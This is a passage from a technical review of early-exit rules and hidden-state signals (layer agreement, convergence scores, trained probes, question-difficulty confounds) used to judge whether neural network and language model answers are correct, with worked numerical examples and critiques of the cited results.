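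Most of this research aims to save computation, so it usually compares the early answer with the network's own answer at full depth, which can be wrong.

### Matching the full network and being right

An early answer has fidelity if it matches the answer at full depth, whether or not that answer is correct. Fidelity is convenient to measure because it doesn't require an answer key.

Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 questions right at full depth, and an exit rule gives the same answer as the full network on 98 of the 100. If the other two answers were right at full depth and are wrong at the exit, the exit accuracy is 78%. If they were wrong and are now right, it is 82%. The exit accuracy differs from the full accuracy by at most the share of answers that changed.

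In all these cases, early exit leaves at least 18 of the network's 20 errors unchanged. With 100% agreement, the exit accuracy would be exactly 80% and all 20 errors would remain. Every early answer would match the network's final answer, but the exit rule would not help a user tell which answers to trust.

Low fidelity to the full network can even be desirable. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, studied an image classifier with a backdoor, meaning that an attacker had trained it to label any image with a small white square as a dog. The full network classified only 12% of such images correctly and labelled 98% of them as dogs, while a classifier attached partway through got 87% right. When the researchers let the network exit as soon as an internal classifier was at least 80% confident, accuracy rose to 84% and the share labelled as dogs fell to 17%. At most 19%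 of the answers with early exit could have matched the full network's, so the exit rule would have failed a fidelity test even though it removed most of the errors.

### Internal classifiers and overthinking

Kaya and colleagues mainly wanted to know how often ordinary image classifiers reach a right answer and then replace it with a wrong one; the backdoor was a side experiment. They attached six internal classifiers at points between 15% and 90% of the way through each network's computation. In their main case study, they froze the original network and trained only the added classifiers, so the network's final answers stayed the same.

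That network got 59% of its test images right, on a task with 200 categories. For 75% of the images, at least one of the seven classifiers (six internal and one final) was right. So for 16% of the images, an internal classifier was right and the final one was wrong. These cases, called overthinking, made up about two fifths of the network's errors.

No exit rule is likely to recover all 16 points, because it would have to identify which of the seven answers was right. Seven differing guesses would also include a right answer more often than one guess does, even if the later layers did not lower accuracy on average. Exiting on confidence raised accuracy from 58.6% to at most 60.4%. The rule tended to miss right answers that the network later replaced with wrong ones, because the internal classifiers gave those answers a probability of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other right answers.

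Kaya and colleagues then used disagreement to flag errors. Their confusion score compares the final probabilities, p(final), with those of each internal classifier, p(i):

confusion = sum over i of ‖p(final) − p(i)‖₁

The distance ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all categories. The confusion score, standardised using its mean and standard deviation on the training images, averaged −0.29 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of wrong answers had less confusion than the average right answer, whereas 24% had more confidence than the average right answer.

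This directly tests whether agreement between layers predicts correctness, and agreement does better than the network's own confidence. But the size of the advantage is uncertain, because the two cut-offs may reject different numbers of right answers. Confidence averaged 0.93 on right answers and can't exceed 1, so a few low values probably pull the average down and leave most right answers above it. If about half or more of the right answers had above-average confusion, the confusion cut-off would be stricter and would catch more errors for that reason alone. Comparing the AUROC of each signal would settle this, because AUROC doesn't depend on a particular cut-off.

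The confusion score also needs the final answer, so the network has to run all its layers first. The score can serve as a warning but not as an exit rule.

### Stopping after several layers agree

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, used agreement between layers as a rule for early exit. They had found that ALBERT, a 12-layer language model, made more errors on a paraphrase task after layer 10, even as its output probabilities became more confident. An exit rule based on high confidence would therefore give no sign that the later layers were less accurate.

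One early-exit rule puts a classifier after every layer and counts how many times in a row the predicted label stays the same. The count returns to zero whenever the label changes, and the network stops when the count reaches a chosen number, called the patience. With a patience of 2, a network whose first four classifiers predict A, B, B and B stops at the fourth layer.

With a patience of 6, ALBERT ran 1.57 times faster, and its average score on eight language tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1, and from 80.4 to 80.9 on separate test data. Part of the gain may come from training the model together with the extra classifiers. On BERT, a similar model, the rule did slightly worse than running every layer, and accuracy on the largest task fell from 84.5% to 83.6%. The difference may arise because ALBERT shares weights between its layers, as a looped network does, and BERT doesn't. Zhou and colleagues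 instead suspect that it arises because BERT's middle layers had never fed an output layer during pretraining.

They also derive a condition under which patience improves accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Let n be the number of internal classifiers, t the patience, q the error rate of each internal classifier and p the error rate of the final one. Patience helps if

n − t < (1/2q)^t × (p/q) − p

With 12 classifiers, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, a patience of 4 satisfies the condition. But the condition isn't sufficient for every pattern of errors. If all the internal classifiers fail on the same 20% of questions, they agree on those wrong answers from the first layer, and the network exits with a 20% error rate instead of 10%.

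Agreement between layers is stronger evidence of a right answer when their errors are more independent. A patience of 4 requires five matching labels in a row. If each layer had an independent 20% chance of error, five given layers would all be right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and all wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. When the five agreed, they would therefore be right 99.9% of the time. If the layers always failed together, they would be right only 80% of the time. Successive layers in a real network fall between these two cases, and probably nearer the second than separate networks would, because each layer starts from the state the previous one produced.

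### Answers that settle early in the network

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, examined at what depth image classifiers settle on each answer. At several depths, they found the 30 training images whose hidden states were closest to that of a new image, and took a vote of their labels. An image's prediction depth is the earliest depth from which every vote onward matches the network's final answer.

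In one study, 250 networks were trained for each of four datasets, each on a random 90% sample of the data, and tested on the images left out. Answers with a small prediction depth were more likely to be right. This supports using early agreement as a confidence signal, but the comparison is between different images, so prediction depth may mainly reflect how hard each image is.

Early agreement predicted even more reliably whether other networks would give the same answer. When the prediction depth was small, nearly all the retrained networks chose the same category, whether or not it was correct. Some images therefore got the same wrong answer from the early layers of many networks. Retraining would not expose these errors, even though it changes all the weights and is therefore a more demanding check than restarting one network. Some of them may be labelling mistakes, since these datasets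 contain mislabelled images.

An exit rule also can't use prediction depth directly, because computing it requires the final answer. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) applies a similar definition to language models and points out the same problem. It also shows how much the measured depth depends on how the hidden states are decoded. For one token in a 32-layer model, the researchers checked every fourth layer. Applying the model's own output layer directly gave the final token only from layer 24 on, while a method that first estimates how the later layers would transform the state gave it from layer 16. The second method saves no computation, but its result suggests that a hidden state can determine the answer well before the usual exits can detect it.

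### Three exit signals in one language model

Text generation complicates early exit, because a changed token can alter everything after it. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, let a model with eight decoder layers exit separately for each token, and compared three signals:

- **Probability gap:** the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.
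- **State similarity:** the cosine similarity between the hidden states of two successive layers.
- **Trained classifier:** a small classifier that estimates whether the current top token matches the last layer's.

They set each signal's threshold on sample prompts so that, with 95% probability, the average difference from the full model's text would stay within a chosen tolerance. The table gives the average number of layers used per token at a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

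| Exit signal | News summaries | English–French translation | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| State similarity | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |

State similarity is the closest of the three measures to latent convergence, but it saved almost no computation on the two longer tasks. Across the full range of thresholds, it often did worse than giving every token the same fixed number of layers. A likely reason is that it ignores how far the top token leads, which the probability gap measures.

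An oracle that exited at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's needed only about 1.5 layers per token to generate summaries, with almost no loss of quality. The difficulty was recognising that layer without seeing the final layer's output.

The trained classifier learns to predict agreement with the last layer (fidelity), while TRM's halting unit learns to predict whether the answer is correct. The two targets differ most on questions the full model gets wrong, where a perfect fidelity classifier would signal an exit as soon as the wrong answer appeared.

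Schuster and colleagues offer a second guarantee, which uses reference answers to limit how much worse the early-exit text may score than the full model's text. In one of their summaries, a looser threshold produced text that was further from the full model's but closer to the reference.

### Detecting a "semantic fixed point"

Gu, Qiao and Luo returned to the hidden state as an exit signal in *Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point* (ICML 2026). They compare a transformer's layers to fixed-point iteration and describe two phases. In the early layers, updates to the hidden state are large and erratic. After a sharp transition, the updates become small and point in nearly the same direction. The researchers attribute this to the model carrying forward a representation it has already formed.

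Their exit rule tests for the second phase. If z(k) is the state after layer k, the next update is

u(k) = z(k+1) − z(k)

The model exits when the normalised size of the update is close to zero and the cosine similarity between successive updates, u(k−1) and u(k), is high. The rule requires no training, and unlike computing output probabilities, it doesn't take more compute as the vocabulary grows.

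Comparing updates is stricter than comparing states. Suppose a state moves from (100, 0) to (100, 1) and back. Successive states have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, so they look settled. But the two updates point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1, so the new rule would not exit.

On question answering and commonsense reasoning, the rule reduced the computation of the 7B and 13B LLaMA-2 models by 30% to 35% while keeping over 98% of their full-depth accuracy. These results are much better than those from state similarity in the earlier language model, although the models and tasks are different.

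The 98% is a ratio of two accuracies, so the test used correct answers, but it isn't the share of questions on which the early and full answers agree. In the example with 80 right answers out of 100, an exit accuracy of 79% would count as keeping 98.75%. Exiting early could produce that result by changing one right answer to a wrong one, or by changing 20 right answers to wrong ones and correcting 19 wrong ones, which would leave only 61 answers the same. The second case is far-fetched if the skipped updates are small, but the ratio alone can't rule it out.

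The ratio also doesn't show whether a settled state is more likely to be right. Testing that would require comparing the updates behind right and wrong answers at the same depth. *Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point* states in its lay summary that a state that barely moves and keeps its direction means "the model has settled on its answer". The paper's result supports this as a claim about when more layers stop helping, but doesn't establish whether the answer is correct.

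Even as a test of finality, the direction condition is weak because small updates in the same direction add up. Ten updates that are each 1% of the state's original size move it by 10% if they are parallel, but only by about 3% if they are all at right angles. A stable direction therefore indicates steady drift, which may increase the current answer's lead or move the state towards another answer. The later layers also have their own weights, so their updates needn't continue in the same direction.

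### Less room for early exit in newer models

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and newer models' predictions seem to settle in later layers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several models with an oracle that compares each layer's output scores over the whole vocabulary with the last layer's. The model exits when the cosine similarity passes a threshold. They chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while losing at most five points of accuracy.

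On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LLaMA-2-7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, Llama 3 8B could skip 0.18%, and Qwen2-7B could skip none. In most of the newer models, the output scores resembled the final ones only near the end of the network. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an exception and skipped 7.26% of its layers. Each test used only 100 questions, so small differences in accuracy are unreliable.

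The 4.69% for LLaMA-2-7B is hard to reconcile with the savings of 30% to 35% that Gu and colleagues obtained on the same model. Wei and colleagues' oracle, which they describe as an upper limit, requires the scores of the entire vocabulary to resemble the final ones. A model can rank the right answer first while thousands of irrelevant scores are still changing, so a rule that tolerates those changes can exit earlier. The two groups also used different tasks. Layers can agree in their scores, their top answers or their hidden states, and these kinds of agreement can occur at very different depths.

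### Overconfident exits and limits on risk

An early exit can also add errors by returning a wrong answer that later layers would have corrected. This happens when an internal classifier is overconfident. *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by treating the weights of each internal classifier as uncertain. The method averages predictions over many plausible settings of those weights and combines the predictions of different exits, so that a classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

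Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, leave the network alone and choose the exit threshold so as to limit the damage. They define two kinds of risk:

performance gap = average of [loss(early answer, truth) − loss(full answer, truth)]

consistency risk = average of loss(early answer, full answer)

If the loss is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the example with 98% agreement has a consistency risk of 2% and a performance gap between −2% and 2%. The researchers measure the chosen risk on a calibration set, allow for the set's limited size, and pick the lowest threshold that keeps the risk within a tolerance.

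Four image classifiers skipped about 61% of their layers on average when calibrated on 100 images with a tolerated performance gap of 5%. The 5% limit was guaranteed on average over possible calibration sets. Requiring it to hold for 90% of those sets reduced the saving to about 46%. On language tasks, Jazbec and colleagues also got larger savings than Schuster and colleagues under the same guarantee. One reason is that their method gives credit when an early exit beats the full model, whereas the earlier method counts such cases as zero.

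Both risks are relative to the full network, and Jazbec and colleagues call them "quite agnostic" to how well that network performs. If the full network is right 60% of the time, a tolerated gap of five points allows accuracy to fall to 55%. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration inputs, and it limits only the average risk, so the risk can be much higher for one group of inputs than for the rest.

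A limit on the total error rate would require comparing the early answer only with the truth, and choosing a threshold might not be enough to meet that limit. If a network is wrong on 20% of questions at its best threshold, no threshold can meet a 5% limit, so the system would have to decline to answer some questions.

In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) model the whole system's risk against the correct answers instead of the last layer's output. During training, they use labelled examples to fit a second, small network that estimates how reliable each exit's probabilities are. The exit score is confidence multiplied by this reliability. An exit with confidence 0.9 and reliability 0.5 scores 0.45, so it fails a threshold of 0.8 that confidence alone would have passed.

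In use, the system tries different thresholds and learns which gives the best balance between a high score and few layers. This made networks 1.70 to 2.10 times faster, with less than a 2% loss in performance. But the system has no correct answers to learn from at this stage, so if the reliability network gives wrong scores to a new kind of input, the thresholds will adapt to those scores. The method improves on raw confidence by learning from past errors, as a probe does, so its success is also weak evidence about convergence itself.

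### Stopping rules for drafts and written reasoning

Similar rules now determine when a model should stop revising a text. A diffusion language model starts with masked positions, predicts all of them at each step, and fills them in over many steps. *Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025) first lets the model refine its predictions without committing to any token. At each step, it computes the KL divergence between the new and previous predictions, averaged over all positions. When the average falls below a threshold, the model starts committing to tokens, and a second threshold determines when the process ends.

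The full method was up to 10.6 times faster and raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 2.9 points. Both the stopping rule and the new way of refining predictions contributed to the gain in accuracy. The researchers write that small changes provide a stopping signal "without certifying correctness". Many papers on early exit leave this distinction implicit.

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, apply the idea to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. After each paragraph, they add the marker that ends the reasoning and measure the entropy of the next token, which is low when the model strongly favours one token. They then remove the marker and continue the reasoning. The model stops reasoning when a running estimate of the entropy's variance falls below a threshold, which indicates that the entropy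 is no longer changing much. On two sets of maths problems, this rule saved 12% to 22% of the tokens without reducing accuracy.

The rule depends on how much the entropy varies, not on its level. An entropy that stays at 0 and one that stays at 1.5 both have zero variance, so the model stops whether it is confident in its answer or permanently undecided. This makes sense for saving computation, since more reasoning may be useless in either case. The level of the entropy would be more relevant for judging the answer, though a model can also be confident and wrong. Wang and colleagues observed that the entropy tends to level off when accuracy does, but accuracy can level off at any value, including zero.

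A rule that uses only the current entropy can stop too early, because entropy can dip briefly while the model is still undecided. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore averages the signal over intermediate answers and looks for a lasting change. The method limits the rate of false alarms, which are stops made before such a change has occurred. Stopping after the model has settled for good on a wrong answer doesn't count as a false alarm.

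## Hidden-state scores and probes in ordinary language models

Early-exit rules use hidden states to decide when a network can stop. The same states might help a user decide whether to trust the finished answer. Researchers have tried this in ordinary language models in two ways. Some use a fixed formula to compute a score from how the states change, which requires no labelled answers. Others train a probe on the states the model produced while giving answers already marked right or wrong.

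If convergence indicated correctness, right answers should come with less movement. In one prominent score of the first kind, they come with more.

### Movement from layer to layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, measure how an answer's hidden state changes between a model's first layer and its last. At each layer they average the states of all the answer's tokens, which gives one vector per layer, h(0) to h(L). They call this series the Chain-of-Embedding. Each step along it has a size and an angle:

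size = ‖h(k+1) − h(k)‖

angle = arccos(cosine similarity of h(k) and h(k+1))

They divide the size of each layer's change to the hidden state by the distance from h(0) to h(L), and each change in angle by the angle between h(0) and h(L), then average both over the layers. The average size is smallest when the state moves in a straight line from h(0) to h(L), and it increases as the path gets longer relative to that distance.

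Suppose a state starts at (1, 0), passes through one intermediate point and ends at (0, 1). If the intermediate point is (3, 3), the path is 5.1 times as long as the straight line, and the angles between successive states are both 45°. If it is (0.1, −0.1), the path is only 1.4 times as long, but the angles are 45° and 135°. The paths for right answers tended to resemble the first example, with larger steps and smaller angles. Those for wrong answers tended to resemble the second, because their intermediate states lay closer to the origin, where a short step can change the angle a lot.

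Two scores combine size and angle. CoE-R subtracts the average relative angle from the average relative size. CoE-C treats each step as an arrow in the plane, with the step's size as its length and the step's angle as its direction, and takes the length of the average arrow. Neither score depends on the order of the steps, so they measure how much the state moves in total, not whether it settles. For example, with equal angles, steps of 8, 4, 2 and 1 score the same as steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8, although the state is slowing down in the first case and speeding up in the second.

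The tests covered six datasets and seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. This table gives the average AUROC for the two scores and for two measures of the model's output probabilities.

| Type of question | Highest token probability | Entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
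| Reading comprehension | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The score improves modestly on output probability and takes very little time to compute. On grade-school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 12.6 seconds to write an answer, and computing the score took about a thousandth of a second. However, the score is a weak filter. On the maths problems, a CoE-C threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers also accepted 73% of the wrong ones, compared with 80% for entropy.

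Answer length could produce part of the pattern. Averaging the states of many tokens cancels out the differences between them, so a longer answer tends to have an average closer to the origin. If a model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones, the paths of the wrong answers will look like the second example for that reason alone.

The direction of the effect is also unreliable. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recomputed both scores on other models and datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, CoE-R averaged 0.47 and CoE-C 0.57, while entropy averaged 0.67. On SciQ, a set of science questions, CoE-R scored 0.32, so it ranked a wrong answer above a right one about two thirds of the time. In the original tests, CoE-R similarly scored 0.38 on maths with Qwen1.5-7B.

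Both papers tested the scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, the original with Llama 3 8B and the later one with Llama 3.1 8B. CoE-C scored 0.75 in the original and 0.71 in the later paper, while CoE-R fell from 0.75 to 0.53. Differences in the prompts and sampled questions may explain some of the drop, but a score that loses nearly all its usefulness between two such similar models isn't safe to use without testing.

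Srey and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the size and angle of the steps, and it consistently separated right from wrong answers better than the fixed formulas did. So the movement between layers carries information about correctness, but whether more movement goes with right or wrong answers varies by model and task.

### Movement along a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate text before they answer, so researchers can also follow the hidden state from the start of the trace to its end. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, cut each trace into segments of 500 tokens and average the states within each segment. With h(1) to h(N) as the averages at one layer, they define three scores:

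net change = ‖h(N) − h(1)‖ / N

cumulative change = sum of ‖h(n) − h(n−1)‖ over all steps

aligned change = average cosine similarity between each step and h(N) − h(1)

Each score is then an average over the model's layers. The tests covered three reasoning models on 198 graduate-level science questions, 30 competition maths problems and 180 route-planning problems, with five traces per question.

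| Score | In traces with right answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | Larger | 0.71 |
| Cumulative change | Smaller | 0.74 |
| Aligned change | Larger | 0.73 |

Among the output measures, the gap between the two highest token scores at the answer had the highest AUROC, at 0.59, while entropy had 0.44. The average step size between layers, which resembles the size part of Chain-of-Embedding, reached 0.58 and varied widely between models and tasks.

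In the successful traces, then, the state ended relatively far from where it began but took a more direct path. Of the three scores, only cumulative change fits the idea that less movement is better, and none measures whether the steps get smaller towards the end.

All three scores also depend on the length of the trace. Suppose every step has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so that traces differ only in how long they are:

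| | 10 segments | 20 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Cumulative change | 9 | 19 |
| Aligned change | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Every score rates a shorter trace as more likely to be correct. If a model writes longer traces when it fails, the scores could predict correctness while reflecting nothing about the hidden states except trace length. Vilas and colleagues tested length alone by choosing the shortest of the five traces for each question, which was 1.4 points less accurate on average than a majority vote. This shows that length is a poor way to choose among answers to the same question. But their AUROC pools traces from all the questions, where length can also indicate how difficult a question is.

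The researchers generated traces one at a time, accepted the first whose score passed a threshold, and took a majority vote if none of the five did. This saved 48% of the tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over always voting. The formulas need no labels, but the researchers set the threshold using questions with known answers. One of the larger gains was for Qwen3 on the maths problems, where accuracy was 70% with voting, 79% to 84% with the three scores, and 80% when choosing the shortest trace. There were only 30 of these problems, so a difference of ten percentage points amounts to three problems.

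A second experiment is better evidence. The researchers stopped all five traces after 2,000 tokens, and a classifier trained on the scores chose one to finish. All five traces addressed the same question and were the same length at that point, so neither difficulty nor length could guide the choice. The chosen trace beat the majority vote by 2.1 points on average and used 61% fewer tokens. I would rather see it compared with a randomly chosen trace, because a majority vote is a weak baseline for route planning, where five traces can easily give five different routes. On the maths problems, one model solved two more problems and the other two models each solved one more.

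### Probes trained on labelled answers

Unlike fixed formulas, which assume a direction in advance, a probe learns it from examples. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small classifiers on the last token's hidden state to predict whether a statement was true. Of the layers they tried in a 32-layer model, some of the intermediate ones worked best. Orgad and colleagues (2025) also found the middle layers more informative, and got the best results from the hidden state at the exact token that gives the answer. Finding that token requires the correct answer or a second model, which limits the method's use.

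Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained a probe on every layer of several models. The best layer was consistently an intermediate one, but its position varied a lot between models and datasets. They tried to predict this position with existing criteria based on the hidden states, including how sharply the state turns from one token to the next, but none worked reliably. Their own criterion uses the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent features needed to describe a layer's states. It picks the first layer where this number reaches a peak that no layer soon after exceeds, and it usually found a layer close to the best.

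They also got better results from the state at the end of an answer's first sentence than at the end of the whole answer, because the later text often repeats itself or drifts off topic. Neither the last layer nor the last token gave the best results, though one would expect both to do so if a settled state were the best evidence of a right answer. However, the last layer also has to prepare the next token, which may crowd out other information whether or not the state has settled.

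Srey and colleagues designed their probe, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), in response to the failures of Chain-of-Embedding. They drop the assumption that states move in a particular way when the answer is right, and assume only that uncertainty affects how widely a token's states spread across the layers. For each token they compute three numbers:

- **Generalised variance** is the logarithm of the determinant of the states' covariance matrix, which measures the volume they spread over.
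- **Circular variance** measures the spread of their directions. It is 1 minus the length of the average state, after scaling every state to length 1.
- **Token entropy** measures the uncertainty of the model's output at that token.

A small transformer reads these numbers in order, along with a compressed version of the hidden states, and learns from labelled answers to predict errors. Keeping the order of the tokens can help locate a mistake. In one example, a sentence wrongly places the city of Praia in Portugal, and the generalised variance jumps at the word "Portugal", which an average over the sentence would hide.

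Across three models and twelve datasets, SIVR averaged an AUROC of 0.795. The next-best method, a probe trained on attention weights and token probabilities, averaged 0.764, and entropy averaged about 0.67. On MMLU, SIVR scored only 0.51 and 0.56 for two of the three models, so even a trained probe can do little better than chance on some sets of questions.

### Why a successful probe need not detect convergence

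SIVR's two measures of spread across layers don't depend on the order of the layers, so they can't always distinguish a state that converges from one that keeps changing. Suppose half of a token's layers point in one direction and half point at right angles to it. The average has length 0.71, so the circular variance is 0.29. It is 0.29 whether the state switches direction once, halfway through, and stays there, or switches back and forth at every layer.

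A probe on a single layer has even less access to convergence, because computing a residual takes two successive states and the probe receives only one. Like the classifier for Huginn's latent states, it can use any information in that state that correlates with correct answers, such as the presence of a familiar name.

Researchers would need a narrower experiment to show that a probe detects convergence. They could train one probe on only the step sizes and another on the full states, then compare how well the two distinguish right from wrong answers to the same questions. If the step-size probe did as well, convergence would be a plausible explanation. A high AUROC from the full-state probe alone is evidence only that the states contain useful information.

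### Transfer to new kinds of question

A probe that relies on the topics in its training data should fail when the topics change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested ITI and MIND, two probes that other researchers had trained to detect factual errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, ITI had an AUROC of 0.83 and MIND 0.75. On two maths datasets and a set of questions about theorems, ITI fell to between 0.46 and 0.48, and MIND to between 0.44 and 0.51. CoE-C, a fixed formula that needs no training, had 0.75 on TruthfulQA and between 0.60 and 0.75 on the others. All these figures come from one model, and the later results for CoE-R suggest that changing the model can hurt a fixed formula's performance as much as changing the questions hurts a probe's.

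Srey and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with Ministral-8B, training on one dataset and testing on another across seven datasets. In the table, the figures for familiar datasets and for entropy are averages calculated from their results on each dataset.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC on the training dataset's own test questions | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed hidden states | 0.71 | 0.49 |
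| Two measures of spread plus entropy | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Full SIVR | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Entropy alone, no training | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The measures of spread transferred much better than the hidden states, as the researchers had hoped. A classifier that sees only three numbers per token has less room to memorise the peculiarities of one dataset. But on unfamiliar datasets, none of the three classifiers matched plain entropy (last row), even though two of them had it as an input. The gap of three to five points is approximate, because the entropy figures may cover a somewhat different selection of questions. Even so, someone who doesn't know what questions are coming would have little reason to prefer a trained classifier over plain entropy.

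### Question difficulty and answer length

The tests so far mostly compare answers to different questions, so a signal can score well by recognising which questions are hard. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds of information with a short formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A score that depends only on the question gives both answers in such a pair the same value, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5.

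A score can have an AUROC of 0.90 without separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. Every answer to the easy question receives the same high score, and every answer to the hard one receives the same low score. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the right answer is to the easy question and the wrong one is to the hard question, so the score ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair incorrectly and ties on the other 18, which count half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

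With one answer per question, λ is zero, and the pooled figure includes no comparisons between answers to the same question. Collecting several answers per question can still leave λ small. Vilas and colleagues had five traces for each of 198 science questions. If 60% of a model's traces are correct, pairs from the same question make up at most 0.5% of all pairs, so the AUROC figures on those questions are based almost entirely on comparisons between different questions.

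Bulut shows how much difference this can make. On 192,000 public traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that did not use the trace reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range other researchers had reported for probes. Bulut also rebuilt, as closely as possible, a published probe that predicts correctness from the first few tokens. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across questions but 0.496 within questions.

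Bulut then ran a test on two small models, with rules fixed in advance. A baseline using only the question's text, topic and difficulty rating predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and the geometry of the hidden states, raised the AUROC to 0.85. The test had only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The measurements also cover only the start of a trace, before the model has done most of its reasoning.

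Signals from later in the trace seem to predict correctness better. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), a study of how hidden states move between reasoning steps, reports an average AUROC of 0.63 from early steps and 0.83 from late ones, still before the model states its answer. Its best predictor reached 0.852, compared with 0.765 for one based on output probabilities. Balancing the lengths of right and wrong traces lowered the best predictor's score only to 0.847, so length explains very little of that result.

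Balancing length doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, however. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) finds that raw measurements of a hidden state's path mix the effects of difficulty and text length, but the path's shape still varies with difficulty after correcting for length. In competitive programming, the hidden states of reasoning-trained models followed more direct paths on harder problems. Direct paths went with right answers in Vilas and colleagues' tests, but the programming result means directness can't simply be a sign of an easy question.

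Some evidence suggests that hidden states carry information beyond the question's difficulty. When Kirin added the looped model Ouro's hidden states to a baseline that already included features of the question, the AUROC rose by only about 0.05. But on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked 74% correctly, compared with 52% for the baseline, though the pairs came from just 43 questions.

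### Confident errors that resist disturbance

Some researchers look at stability more directly, by disturbing a model slightly and measuring how much its hidden state moves. If wrong answers were fragile, this would expose them. Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, argues that some confident errors are as stable as correct answers, and begins with a linear model of a system that estimates a hidden quantity x from observations y:

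new estimate = A × estimate + K × (y − H × estimate)

A describes how x changes over time, H describes how x produces the observation, and K sets how strongly the system corrects its estimate when the observation differs from its prediction. Apart from noise, each update multiplies the error in the estimate by A − KH. The loop is stable if repeated multiplication by A − KH shrinks every error.

A stable loop can still converge to the wrong value. Suppose x is fixed at 10, with A = 1, H = 1 and K = 0.5, so that each update moves the estimate halfway to the sensor reading. If the sensor always reads 12, an estimate that starts at 0 moves to 6, 9, 10.5 and so on towards 12, as it would from any other starting point. The error comes from the sensor's constant bias, which the loop can't detect. Without such a bias or some other mismatch between the model and the world, the errors would average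 out to zero, so stability alone doesn't create the false fixed point. Okutomi presents the model as motivation and doesn't claim that transformers work this way.

The experiment used yes-or-no factual questions and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Okutomi added a little random noise to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the question's tokens, and divided the distance the final hidden state moved by the size of the noise. A fragile answer would have a high ratio.

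| Model | How much more the state moved for confident errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | −2.8% to 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.1% | −1.0% to 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | −5.9% to 6.9% |

Okutomi had decided to treat differences within 10% as practically equal. Two of the models met that standard, and the result for the third was inconclusive. Asking the models to criticise their own answers made their states less sensitive overall, which is another reason not to take a steady state as a sign of truth.

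Okutomi collected the answers and confidence ratings from a different model, gpt-4.1-mini, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those answers also determined which questions counted as confident errors, which weakens the result. If they did, the experiment measured how three models respond to questions that a fourth got wrong, and a small difference would be unsurprising. Because Okutomi added the noise to the input, the experiment tests sensitivity to changes in the question's representation, not whether the state settles from layer to layer.

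*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between transient errors, which come with low confidence and change under small disturbances, and stubborn errors, which do neither. It notes that stubborn errors pass the same stability test as well-learned facts. This is partly true by definition, since an error must be stable to count as stubborn, so the distinction doesn't show how common such errors are.

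Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, do offer a count. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 grade-school maths problems and sorted its answers by correctness and stability:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 56 | 44 | 56% |
| Unstable | 249 | 151 | 62% |

Of the answers, 8.8% were stable but wrong, and 49.8% were unstable but right. Stable answers were right slightly less often, but the six-point gap could easily be due to chance, since only 100 answers were stable. Used as a confidence signal, this classification would have an AUROC of about 0.48.

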